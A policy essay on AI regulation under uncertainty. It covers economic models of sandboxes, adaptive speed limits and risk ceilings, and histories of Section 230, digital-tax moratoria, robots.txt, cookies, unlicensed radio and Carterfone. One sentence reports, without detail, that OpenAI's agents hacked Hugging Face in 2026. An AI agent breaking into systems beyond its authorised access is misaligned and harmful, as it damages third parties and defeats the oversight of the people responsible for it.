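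One option is to test the technology on a small scale first. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) assumes that developers and regulators disagree about the risks and that regulators can't observe what developers expect. Under these assumptions, taxes on harm don't produce the best outcome. The paper proposes that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial in a sandbox, a restricted test environment, and use the trial's results to decide whether to release the technology publicly or withdraw it.

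*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The company can't scale back down. It learns both from scaling and as time passes, and it always knows at least as much as the regulator. It will also take more risk than society would, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants.

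They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. If the company has no private information, the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, and the cap achieves this. If the company goes slower than the cap, it must have a reason to be cautious, and because the company is more eager than society, that caution is good for society too.

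They also prove that, if there are finitely many levels of technology, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never later want to abandon for a better one. That is useful because companies, knowing that governments change their minds, may slow down or speed up to influence the next rule.

The cap can only be as good as the regulator's information, so this argument supports reporting duties and expert staff as well as speed limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. They write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

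*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator that wants to promise both that the monthly chance of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no milestone in AI development will arrive more than a fixed number of months late. The deadline stands for the risk that a rival country catches up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

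Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its example, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up, which gives the regulator 30 months in total. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the example implies, no policy can keep both promises.

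At a productivity of 0.69 or above, one policy can. The developer spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, the original path takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go on producing safety research. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the one in the example, the version of the policy with the smallest loss would reduce that value by 4.1%. Knowing more about safety research would therefore avoid much of the loss, and an early rule that imposes little burden might provide that knowledge.

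In Gan's model, slowing down can increase risk because a dangerous system stays dangerous while everyone waits. If safety research achieved nothing, capping capability research at 7.7% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. With the usual amount of safety research, an extra month of delay is most valuable at the beginning and does harm after about month 16. If stronger models made safety research much more productive and early findings went out of date, the best time to pause would be later, around month nine.

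Gan notes that the numbers are judgments rather than estimates, and that other forecasters put the danger much lower. The model also assumes that regulators can measure the danger and that companies obey. It treats the race with a rival as a fixed deadline, although a real rival would respond.

### Risks without probabilities and governments that don't optimize

All of this reasoning requires a value for p, or something like it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper cites a study of forecasts of the worst AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differ by a factor of about 100. In the reporting example, the law is worthwhile only if p is above about 7%, even when officials are certain to act. Someone who thinks p is 10% should support the law and someone who thinks it is 0.1% should oppose it, and the formula can't show which estimate is right.

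Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, think standard cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to AI regulation. One alternative they discuss is break-even analysis, which works out how likely or how large a harm would have to be to justify a rule's costs. They also recommend that the government treat a rule as an investment it can later delay, expand, revise or abandon, and that it lean toward caution in the meantime.

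A break-even calculation still requires somebody to describe the harm. The forest example worked because somebody had already thought of the drug, but a risk nobody has thought of has no p or D to put into the calculation. The OECD chapter argues that quasi-option value still applies when probabilities are unknown, as long as waiting might reveal them, but that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. Koh and Sanguanmoo avoid assuming *how* a company learns, but they still assume a technology is either good or bad, with an agreed probability for each.

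The theory gives only a rough idea of which rules are likely to be useful against unforeseen risks. Staff who know how to test models would probably help with many different dangers, while a reporting threshold can miss the danger that matters, as California's did.

The models also assume that a government will make the best choice once it knows what that is. In Arrow and Fisher's formula, the "max" in E[max(F, A)] means that the government reads the botanists' report and makes the better choice. Suppose it does so only with probability q, and otherwise leaves the forest standing out of habit. Waiting is then worth 150 + 50q, which beats clearing the forest now only if q is above 0.6.

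So the case for waiting depends on competent future officials as much as the case for cheap early rules does. Nobody can work out q from theory, and the best evidence about it is what governments have done with the early rules they had.

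## What became of the early rules for the internet?

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, its plan for the internet. The framework recommended that the private sector lead and that governments avoid new taxes, tariffs and restrictions. Thierer and others who want light regulation of AI often cite this period as proof that restraint works. The internet did grow, but that doesn't show whether restraint also left later governments free to change course. Most of the internet's early rules are now old enough to help answer that question.

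### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held Prodigy, an early online service, responsible for a user's posts, which a brokerage firm considered libelous. Because Prodigy used software and board leaders to remove offensive posts from its message boards, the judge treated it as a publisher, like a newspaper. Four years earlier a federal court had compared CompuServe, which had no editorial control over the forum in question, to a newsstand, which is liable only if it knows, or should know, what is in the papers it sells. According to *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service report (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), the New York judge stressed that Prodigy's choice to moderate had exposed it to greater liability.

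Two members of the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wanted to remove this penalty for moderating. Their proposal became Section 230, which Congress passed in February 1996. Under its first part, the law does not treat a website or other online service as the publisher of what others post. The second part protects services that remove material they consider objectionable, if they act in good faith. Cox told the House he did not want "a Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats". Section 230 is a promise not to regulate, and it binds the states too because it overrides conflicting state laws.

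Section 230's protection of online services from lawsuits over users' posts seemed a small commitment in 1996, because it needed no budget and the industry was small. The burden fell on people who were hurt by a post and had nobody else to sue. Congress put Section 230 in the same law as a ban on sending indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in June 1997, less than seventeen months after it became law, but Section 230 is now in its thirty-first year.

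Ken Zeran was one of the people Section 230 left worse off. In April 1995 his phone began to ring constantly, he told NPR for *The story of Section 230 goes back to an AOL troll* (2021). Somebody had posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing, with Zeran's home number. AOL took the advertisement down, but a similar one replaced it. Zeran sued, arguing that AOL had a duty to act once he had told it about the posts. This was the newsstand standard, which he argued still applied because Section 230 mentions only publishers and speakers.

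In 1997 a federal appeals court disagreed. The judges reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, and that a service that became liable whenever someone complained would delete almost anything that anyone complained about. The court could have read the law as overturning the Prodigy ruling, as Congress wanted, and still let Zeran's claim proceed. Other appeals courts largely followed the broader reading. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2020 that a modest reading of the text was "a far cry from what has prevailed in court". The rule that lasted therefore came partly from three judges interpreting a law less than two years old.

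The broad reading of Section 230 also cut off much of the evidence about online services that Dickinson and Frazier expect lawsuits to produce. Brannon and Holmes cite a survey by the law professor David Ardia, who found that almost all federal decisions on Section 230 up to September 2009 came before trial, either on a motion to dismiss or at summary judgment. A lawsuit that ends on a motion to dismiss usually ends before the plaintiff can demand the company's internal documents.

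Congress has amended the section twice. In 1998 it added a duty to tell customers about parental controls. In 2018 it passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which removed the shield from some civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. FOSTA also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

FOSTA is not an encouraging example of later lawmakers using an option left open to them. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the vote because it could not be sure which ads might expose the whole site to a lawsuit. Five days before the president signed the bill, federal agents used existing laws to seize Backpage, the site that had prompted it. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that prosecutors had brought one case under the law's new criminal provision in three years.

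Some legislators now want to repeal the shield entirely. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) has ten sponsors, five from each party. It would repeal the section two years after enactment so that people harmed online can sue, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Dick Durbin's office. Congress could use the delay to agree on a replacement, but the repeal would take effect if it failed to do so. The bill has been waiting on the Commerce Committee, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A House bill would end the section on December 31, 2026, but it is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker entry *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*.

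Neither looks close to passing. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing, *Liability or Deniability?* (2026), in March for Section 230's thirtieth anniversary. Senators appeared to oppose full repeal, and the witnesses preferred narrower laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal*.

Judges have moved further than Congress. Thousands of plaintiffs, including school districts and state attorneys general, accuse Meta and other companies of designing their products to addict children. They base their claims on product features, hoping courts will agree that a complaint about design does not treat the company as the publisher of anyone's posts. The trial court accepted this argument for some features and rejected it for others. Meta appealed at once, arguing that Section 230 gives it a right not to face trial.

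In August 2026 the federal appeals court in San Francisco dismissed the appeal. In its opinion, available in FindLaw's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the court treated Section 230 as a defense to liability, which a company can raise on appeal after a final judgment. About 2,400 lawsuits can therefore go ahead, and the first trials brought by school districts start in February 2027, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230*. The court did not decide how far Section 230's protection extends, but that protection is worth much less to a company that has to go through discovery (the exchange of evidence) and a trial before it can appeal.

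Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), by Mike Masnick, a longtime defender of Section 230, argues that courts have spent three or four years removing a good part of the law's usefulness while Congress only talked about reform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that services will take down lawful speech when they receive spurious legal threats (EFF). The judges who ruled against Zeran had the same worry. They could not measure it in 1997, and after thirty years of a nearly uniform national rule, there is still little evidence of what American websites would do without one.

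### Two temporary bans from 1998

Cox and Wyden also wanted to prevent thousands of states, counties and cities from each taxing the young internet in its own way. Their Internet Tax Freedom Act became law in October 1998. For three years it barred state and local governments from taxing internet access, and from taxing online commerce more heavily than the same business done offline. States that already taxed access could keep doing so. Congress also created a commission to study the subject, so that it would know more when the ban expired. The commission reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations.

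The ban did not exempt online shopping from ordinary sales tax, though people often blame it for that. Online retailers avoided collecting the tax for years because of an unrelated 1992 Supreme Court decision.

Congress renewed the ban in 2001, let it lapse for thirteen months from November 2003, renewed it retroactively, and renewed it again in 2007. The renewals also broadened the ban. In 2004, for instance, Congress extended it to the broadband service that telephone companies sold, which some states had been taxing as telecommunications. By 2014 legislators were extending the ban through successive spending bills, and in February 2016 they made it permanent in a section of a customs law. The last states that taxed internet access had to stop in mid-2020.

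States gave up very little revenue in 1998 because most households were not online. By the time Congress debated a permanent ban on taxing internet access, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost the few states that still taxed access several hundred million dollars a year. The other states had never had the chance to tax access, so they lost potential revenue too.

The expiry dates had at least given the states' allies leverage. In 2014 Durbin and other senators tried to pair renewal of the ban with a bill that would let states collect sales tax from out-of-state online retailers. Making the ban permanent removed that leverage. The states gained the power to collect the tax in 2018 without Congress acting, when the Supreme Court overturned its 1992 decision.

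The act still constrains states in ways nobody planned. Google was less than two months old when the ban became law. In 2021 Maryland passed a tax on digital advertising revenue, which would fall mainly on companies like Google. Opponents argued that it illegally taxed online business, and a state judge agreed in 2022. Maryland's highest court threw out the ruling the next year on procedural grounds.

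Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) made a similar promise in May 1998, five months before Congress did. They declared that they would continue not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". The declaration needed renewal roughly every two years, and no member could use WTO dispute procedures to punish another for breaking it. The promise cost members little because few products were traded digitally, as Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

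The moratorium lapsed in 1999 and 2003, when ministerial conferences collapsed over other matters, and members later restored it both times. As films, books and software moved online, several developing countries came to think they were giving up customs revenue and a way to protect their own digital companies. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block renewal. Members extended it that year with an end date, and in 2024 they agreed that it would expire at the next conference or on March 31, 2026, whichever came first.

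Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, at the end of March 2026 and did not agree on an extension, so the moratorium expired even though hardly anyone there was demanding its end. India and South Africa had stopped insisting that it expire. The United States had wanted a permanent ban but was willing to accept an extension until the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years, as in the past. According to the American account in USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed and Brazil and Türkiye blocked them. The WTO decides by consensus, so two members could prevent an extension.

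Türkiye announced in May that it would not block a temporary extension. The WTO's General Council still ended its October meeting without a decision on the lapsed moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

In the meantime, members that account for about 70% of world trade have agreed on a way to bring a separate e-commerce agreement into force among themselves, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). Another coalition, of 23 members, pledged not to charge one another duties on electronic transmissions from May 8. Both commitments cover the content of a transmission, such as a downloaded film, as well as the signal that carries it. Members had disagreed for years about whether the 1998 declaration covered content too. The e-commerce agreement's ban on duties is meant to be permanent.

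The legal standing of that agreement is in dispute. India and Pakistan have questioned whether its 67 participants may use WTO staff and institutions for a pact the full membership never approved. The United States and Brazil joined them in July, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States criticized the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the agreement's depositary, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

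Brazil's objection helped end the worldwide ban on customs duties on digital trade. Then in August, Brazil enacted an agreement that forbids these duties within Mercosur, a South American trade bloc (Fonseca, 2026, *Brazil Enacts Mercosur E-commerce Agreement Into Law*).

The two bans had nearly the same starting point, but the U.S. ban is now permanent and the WTO ban has lapsed. The main difference is who could stop a renewal. In Washington, supporters needed a majority and a bill that had to pass, and they could attach a popular tax break to government funding. At the WTO, any single member could refuse, and renewal came up at each conference alongside everything else, so members used it to bargain for concessions.

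The moratorium may never have closed off any options. No member charged duties on electronic transmissions in 28 years, and Jose attributes this more to practical difficulty than to the promise. Customs officers would have to decide what the product is, where it came from, what it is worth and when it was imported. Indonesia went furthest by creating a tariff category for digital goods, but it set the rate at zero. Some economists argue that the revenue would be small and that ordinary consumption taxes would raise it more efficiently, although many developing countries have weak tax systems and would rather use customs. The trade lawyers Stoel, Wessel and colleagues expect the lapse to have little immediate effect, partly because many countries have already promised in other agreements not to charge duties.

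The WTO's members also learned little while the moratorium lasted. In 1998 ministers set up a work program alongside it and assigned questions to the General Council and four other bodies. The questions included whether digital products count as goods or services and how the lost duties would affect poor countries. By 2026 members had renewed the moratorium many times but still had not agreed on what "electronic transmissions", the term that defines its scope, meant.

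### robots.txt

Engineers wrote some of the internet's early rules, and one of the simplest is a text file. In the early 1990s people began writing crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and download what they find. Some crawlers overloaded servers or fetched the same pages repeatedly. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed that each website keep a file called robots.txt listing the areas that crawlers should avoid. Members of a mailing list agreed on the format that June. They warned in the document that nobody enforced the convention or could guarantee that future crawlers would follow it.

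A website owner could write a robots.txt file in a few minutes, and a crawler could read it with one extra request. The large search engines complied for more than twenty years, though no law required it. They wanted pages to index, and an owner who was annoyed enough could block their crawlers by technical means. Site owners wanted visitors from search, and the file let both sides avoid that conflict.

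Compliance with robots.txt was never complete. In 2000 eBay had to go to court to stop Bidder's Edge, a site that compared auction listings, from crawling its pages. It won by arguing that the crawling was a trespass on its computers. In 2017 the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, announced that it would stop treating robots.txt as binding because instructions written for search engines did not suit an archive.

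The robots.txt convention went 28 years without becoming an official standard. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9309, written by Koster and three Google engineers. Most of the document settles details that crawlers had handled differently. For instance, if a server error prevents a crawler from reading the file, the crawler must assume the whole site is off limits. If the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch anything. RFC 9309 also states that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

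OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months later, and website owners started using robots.txt to keep their writing out of AI training, a purpose Koster had not had in mind. OpenAI published the name of its crawler in August 2023 so that sites could exclude it. In September, Google introduced a separate label that let a site refuse AI training and still appear in search results. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 websites whose text appears in AI training data for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). They estimated that within one year sites had fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

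AI crawlers do not always obey robots.txt. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and watched 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% by the middle of 2025. TollBit benefits from alarming publishers, and its customers are not a random sample of the web, but the university experiment also found that bots often did not comply.

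The incentives had changed, because a search engine sends visitors to the pages it has crawled, whereas a chatbot that answers the question itself often doesn't. It has also become harder to define a crawler. Google and Perplexity both say in their documentation that their tools generally ignore robots.txt when fetching a particular page for a user, since a person requested it. The operator of an AI agent that reads fifty pages for one user could give the same justification for each page.

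In 2025 the IETF set up a working group to agree on a vocabulary for telling AI companies how they may use a page. Site owners could put these terms in robots.txt or send them with the page itself. The group missed its first deadline, in August 2025, and its members disagreed over basic matters such as how to distinguish search from AI. Even a finished vocabulary would only express a preference, which AI companies could ignore. Companies such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, have started to block AI crawlers outright.

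AI companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models commit to using crawlers that follow RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard. In the United States, however, a federal judge in New York in December 2025 rejected a publisher's argument that OpenAI had bypassed an access control by ignoring robots.txt. The judge compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

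Of the internet's early rules, this is the clearest case of a low-effort convention keeping an option open. European officials could point to a format that millions of sites already used instead of having to invent one. In the meantime, the convention was far less useful as protection.

### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and that the browser sends back on later visits. Lou Montulli devised it in 1994 at Netscape, the leading browser company, so that an online shop could remember what was in a customer's basket. A web page can include images from other companies' servers, and those servers can set cookies too. An advertising network with banners on a thousand sites can use these "third-party cookies" to recognize the same browser on all of them.

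Engineers at the IETF noticed the danger early. In February 1997, the IETF published RFC 2109, the first official cookie standard, written by Montulli and David Kristol of Bell Labs. It required browsers to refuse cookies from a server the user had not chosen to visit. Browser makers could offer a setting that allowed these cookies, but it had to be off by default.

Blocking third-party cookies by default was a small change for browser makers, but it threatened the whole business of advertising networks such as DoubleClick. Kristol describes the industry's objections in *HTTP Cookies: Standards, Privacy, and Politics* (2001). Netscape and Microsoft, whose browsers nearly everyone used, went on accepting third-party cookies. The IETF kept the restriction in a revised standard in 2000, which browser makers also mostly ignored. In 2011 the IETF dropped the restriction and published RFC 6265,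 which describes how browsers actually handle cookies, calls third-party cookies worrisome, and endorses no particular policy on them.

The engineers foresaw the harm while the technology was still easy to change, which Collingridge thought would seldom happen. But they had no power over the companies that had to make the change, so a better forecast would not have helped.

Changing the default later was possible for some companies and very hard for others. Apple's Safari browser restricted third-party cookies from its launch in 2003 and blocked them all in 2020. Apple earns little from advertising on other people's websites. Google, which earns a great deal from it, announced in January 2020 that its Chrome browser would drop the cookies within two years. It postponed the date three times, and in 2024 and 2025 it abandoned the plan. By then an industry relied on the cookies. In a 2019 experiment,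 Google had found that large publishers' advertising revenue fell by 52% on average when it disabled them. Britain's competition regulator had also worried that removing them would strengthen Google against its rivals, which gave the regulator a reason to defend the old default.

Do Not Track, an attempt to let users refuse tracking with one setting, failed for similar reasons. Researchers proposed it in 2009 as a signal that browsers would send to every site and that advertisers could choose to honor. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that its browser would send the signal by default, advertising groups said that it no longer expressed the user's choice and that they would disregard it. The web standards group working on it closed in 2019 without agreeing on a standard.

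Its successor, Global Privacy Control, sends almost the same signal but has had more effect because California treats it as a legally valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring the signal. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

### Did light regulation keep options open?

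Governments followed two policies toward the early internet, which the usual claim about it treats as one. The first was to pass no law. Governments did this with crawlers and, in the United States, largely with cookies, and they were later able to legislate on both. The second was to pass a law, or sign a declaration, that forbids regulation. Section 230, the tax ban and the customs moratorium are examples, as in its way was the Federal Communications Commission's decision to keep data services out of telephone regulation. These promises were among the hardest of the internet's early rules to change. Congress has narrowed Section 230's protection once in thirty years and has only ever expanded the ban on access taxes. The moratorium ended because governments disagreed over how long to extend it.

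A promise not to regulate can also stop anyone from finding out what regulation would do. If Texas and Oregon had been free to adopt the newsstand standard for websites in 2005, other states could have watched whether online forums shut down there. Section 230 prevented this by overriding state laws. People who have to comply with a bad restriction usually know what they have lost, and they complain. It is much harder to identify the people who might have won a lawsuit, or worked for a domestic software company that a tariff would have protected.

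One good objection to treating the promises as a special case is that restrictions also become hard to change. In 2009 the European Union began requiring websites to get consent before storing most cookies, which led to the widely disliked pop-up banners. The European Commission proposed a replacement law in 2017, and legislators argued over it for eight years before the Commission decided to withdraw it.

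The other objection is that Section 230 may have survived because legislators disagree about what should replace it. Brannon and Holmes describe some bills that would push websites to take down more and others that would push them to leave more up. Such disagreement can keep a law in place for decades without lock-in. Section 230's defenders would add that protection for speech ought to be hard to repeal, because politicians will always be tempted to weaken it. The law also kept options open for the people who built review sites, forums and Wikipedia, none of which could have checked every post in advance.

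Neither objection supports the claim that promising not to regulate keeps a *government's* options open. The internet's history supports waiting only in the narrower sense of leaving the question alone, and even that made later change harder. While American legislators left cookies alone, advertisers built an industry on browser makers' default, and by the time Google wanted to change it, the change threatened half of many publishers' advertising income.

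## What became of the early rules for telephone and radio networks?

People first reached the internet over telephone lines, and many now reach it by radio. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications networks, already had decades of rules for both. All but the weakest radio transmitters needed a license, and customers could attach only the telephone company's equipment to their lines. Because these rules prohibited new equipment by default, a regulator who waited to learn more left the prohibitions in place. Some of the most useful early rules lifted a prohibition before anyone knew what people would build.

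### Unlicensed radio

Most radio transmitters concentrate their signal in a narrow channel. Military engineers developed an alternative, spread spectrum, to resist jamming. A spread-spectrum transmitter spreads its signal thinly over a wide band, either by combining it with a fast code or by hopping between frequencies. A receiver that knows the pattern can still pick out the signal, and other users of the band experience little interference.

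In 1979 Stephen Lukasik, the FCC's chief scientist, asked Michael Marcus, an engineer at a Pentagon research institute, which technologies the agency's rules were holding back. Marcus named spread spectrum, among others, and soon joined the FCC. Companies had little reason to invest in civilian uses of spread spectrum because they could not tell whether the FCC would let them sell the result. According to Marcus's own account, *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History* (Marcus Spectrum Solutions), the staff wanted to remove that risk while protecting existing users from interference.

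The FCC paid MITRE, a research contractor, $55,652 to study the options, according to Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Where Did Wi-Fi and Bluetooth Come From?* The study raised the possibility of using the ISM bands, which regulators had set aside for industrial, scientific and medical machines. Microwave ovens leak radio noise into one of these bands, so they seemed poorly suited to communication.

Hewlett-Packard supported the FCC's first proposal, in 1981, but most of the industry opposed it, according to a talk Marcus gave to IEEE 802, an engineering standards committee. In 1984 the staff narrowed the plan to three ISM bands, largely because established users resisted sharing other frequencies. Even makers of cordless phones objected because they feared the FCC would neglect their own request for frequencies.

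On May 9, 1985, the FCC adopted a rule that let devices transmit at up to one watt without a license, for almost any purpose, as long as they used one of two spread-spectrum techniques. Marcus writes in *Wi-Fi and Bluetooth* (2009) that the decision did not start as an attempt to bring specific products to market. Mark Fowler, who chaired the FCC at the time, later called the rules one of the agency's significant achievements but doubted that anyone thought so then, according to remarks on Marcus's blog, SpectrumTalk (2008).

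Most American cordless phones came to operate under these rules, as did Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. Engineers spent most of the 1990s agreeing on a Wi-Fi standard, and computer makers began selling Wi-Fi to households in 1999. The economist Raul Katz estimated the total economic value of unlicensed spectrum at $222 billion in 2013. Companies that depend on unlicensed radio, such as Microsoft, cite his work, but even one hundredth of that sum would be about 40,000 times the price of the MITRE study.

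The FCC's rule is the strongest historical case for adopting a cheap rule to keep options open, although it would not have produced Wi-Fi on its own. The FCC spent little, gave up frequencies that few companies wanted, and did not have to guess how they would be used.

The rule needed officials who would defend it. Marcus persisted for about five years. Within six months of the decision, the FCC reorganized his office and moved him to an ill-defined job in its enforcement arm, where he stayed for about seven years. He blames industry hostility for the move. His experience is unlikely to encourage other officials to propose similar rules.

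The rule also had to stay general, and an amendment nearly made it too narrow. Some early manufacturers saved money by building devices that barely spread their signal. Their competitors complained, and in 1990 the FCC added a minimum for processing gain, a measure of how much the spreading helps the receiver. Marcus thought customers would abandon the bad devices without any new rule. Years later, people inside and outside the FCC questioned whether the first popular version of Wi-Fi met the minimum. Nobody formally objected, and the FCC decided not to pursue the matter. A stricter reading of the amendment could have kept Wi-Fi off the market.

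Later officials also had to keep loosening the rule. HomeRF, a rival to Wi-Fi, asked for a change that would let its devices run faster. Companies backing Wi-Fi, which owed their own market to the open rule, fought the request at the FCC and delayed it for more than a year, during which HomeRF lost its chance to compete. The FCC limited these bands to two spread-spectrum techniques until 2002, when it dropped the restriction, as InternetNews' *FCC Amends Part 15 Wireless Rules* describes. Faster Wi-Fi depended on this change because it uses a different technique.

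A mass market developed fourteen years after the rule, so a five-year or even ten-year sunset clause could have ended the rule before anyone knew what it was worth.

Two features of the case limit what we can conclude from it about risk. First, the FCC did not foresee the benefits, but it understood the main harm, radio interference, and the one-watt limit kept that harm small. The argument for low-burden AI rules concerns harms that nobody can yet describe. Second, the rule also closed an option, because with billions of devices in use, the FCC could hardly sell the most popular of the three bands to a single company now. That loss was easy to accept in 1985 because few buyers would have wanted the band.

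This rule is also easier to remember than similar ones because it succeeded. In 1993 the FCC set aside frequencies near 1.9 gigahertz for unlicensed devices, but manufacturers first had to help pay to move the existing users, and few products appeared for years.

### Carterfone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, banned customers from attaching any device it had not supplied. The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. In 1956 a federal appeals court ruled that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T's revised terms still banned most connections, but the FCC let them take effect.

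Thomas Carter, a Dallas inventor, tested those terms. His Carterfone was a cradle for a telephone handset that let a caller talk to someone on a two-way radio. Between 1959 and 1966 he made about 4,500 and sold 3,500. The telephone companies warned customers that they could face penalties for using one. Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court sent the question to the FCC.

AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would hold the system back by resisting improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC answered this second, lock-in argument in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). Telephone companies could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved, and anyone whose device no longer met the standards would have to rebuild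 it or stop using it. The FCC thus decided in advance who would pay for later changes, which made them easier to carry out.

The FCC found that the ban had been unlawful from the beginning because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. Bernard Strassburg, an FCC official, had helped make this ruling possible. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, Strassburg's staff required AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, although the FCC had readily accepted vaguer arguments in the 1940s and 1950s.

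AT&T gave way only in part. From January 1969 it let customers connect their own equipment, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied. Customers still had to get the ordinary telephone dial from the telephone company. By 1974 AT&T had nearly a hundred kinds of these devices, and by July 1978 there were 160,000 in use, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. A company that wanted to sell a modem, which lets a computer send data over a telephone line, therefore needed a part from AT&T, its largest competitor.

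State regulators opposed opening the network further. AT&T's profits on equipment and long-distance calls helped keep local rates low, and competition threatened to raise them. In 1973 the state regulators' association published a review of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded that connecting it to the network had harmed service. Five weeks later the FCC examined the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Nebraska tried to limit such connections by requiring a permit for any private switchboard connected to lines within the state.

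In October 1975 the FCC replaced AT&T's judgment about which equipment could connect directly to the telephone network with a published test. The registration scheme ran to 112 pages of procedures and specifications. Equipment that met them could plug straight into the network, while other equipment still needed the protective device. AT&T had to certify its own equipment too. AT&T and several states challenged the scheme in court, and the FCC put off its full start until June 1977. The courts upheld the scheme.

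The registration scheme let a household buy a modem from any of a number of manufacturers and plug it in without asking anyone, which made home internet access much cheaper and simpler. Jason Oxman, an FCC lawyer writing about the FCC's record, goes further in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (1999). He argues that without the scheme people could not have connected their modems, and the internet would probably not have developed. That claim is too strong, because people could already connect modems through AT&T's protective devices or by resting a handset in a cradle, much as the Carterfone did.

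Carterfone did well as an early rule. It lasted for decades, engineers could update the specifications without reopening the principle, and manufacturers used the freedom it gave them to make answering machines, fax machines and modems. But the principle achieved very little by itself. In the 21 years between the Hush-A-Phone ruling and the full start of registration, the FCC had to strike down one set of AT&T's terms, study the data on another, write technical criteria and win in court against the states. An agency without engineers and lawyers could have announced the same principle in 1968 and left AT&T in control.

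### The line between basic and enhanced services

In 1966, three years before researchers first linked computers in the network that became the internet, the FCC asked how it should treat computer services that ran over telephone lines. Its final decision, in 1971, left data processing unregulated because the market was easy to enter. But the FCC feared that telephone companies would overcharge competing data processors for lines, so it let telephone companies offer data processing only through separate affiliates.

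A second inquiry, which ended in 1980, separated regulated from unregulated services more carefully. The FCC regulated basic services, which only moved information from one place to another, but not enhanced services, which added computer processing, as voicemail does and internet access later did. Telephone companies still had to sell basic service to competing data companies on the same terms as to their own.

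Admirers credit these Computer Inquiries with making the internet possible. Robert Cannon (2003) concludes more cautiously in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* that they contributed to its success. Advocates of light regulation cite the inquiries as proof that restraint works. But John Blevins (2016) points out in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"* that the FCC showed restraint only toward the services that ran over the telephone network, and went on regulating the network itself.

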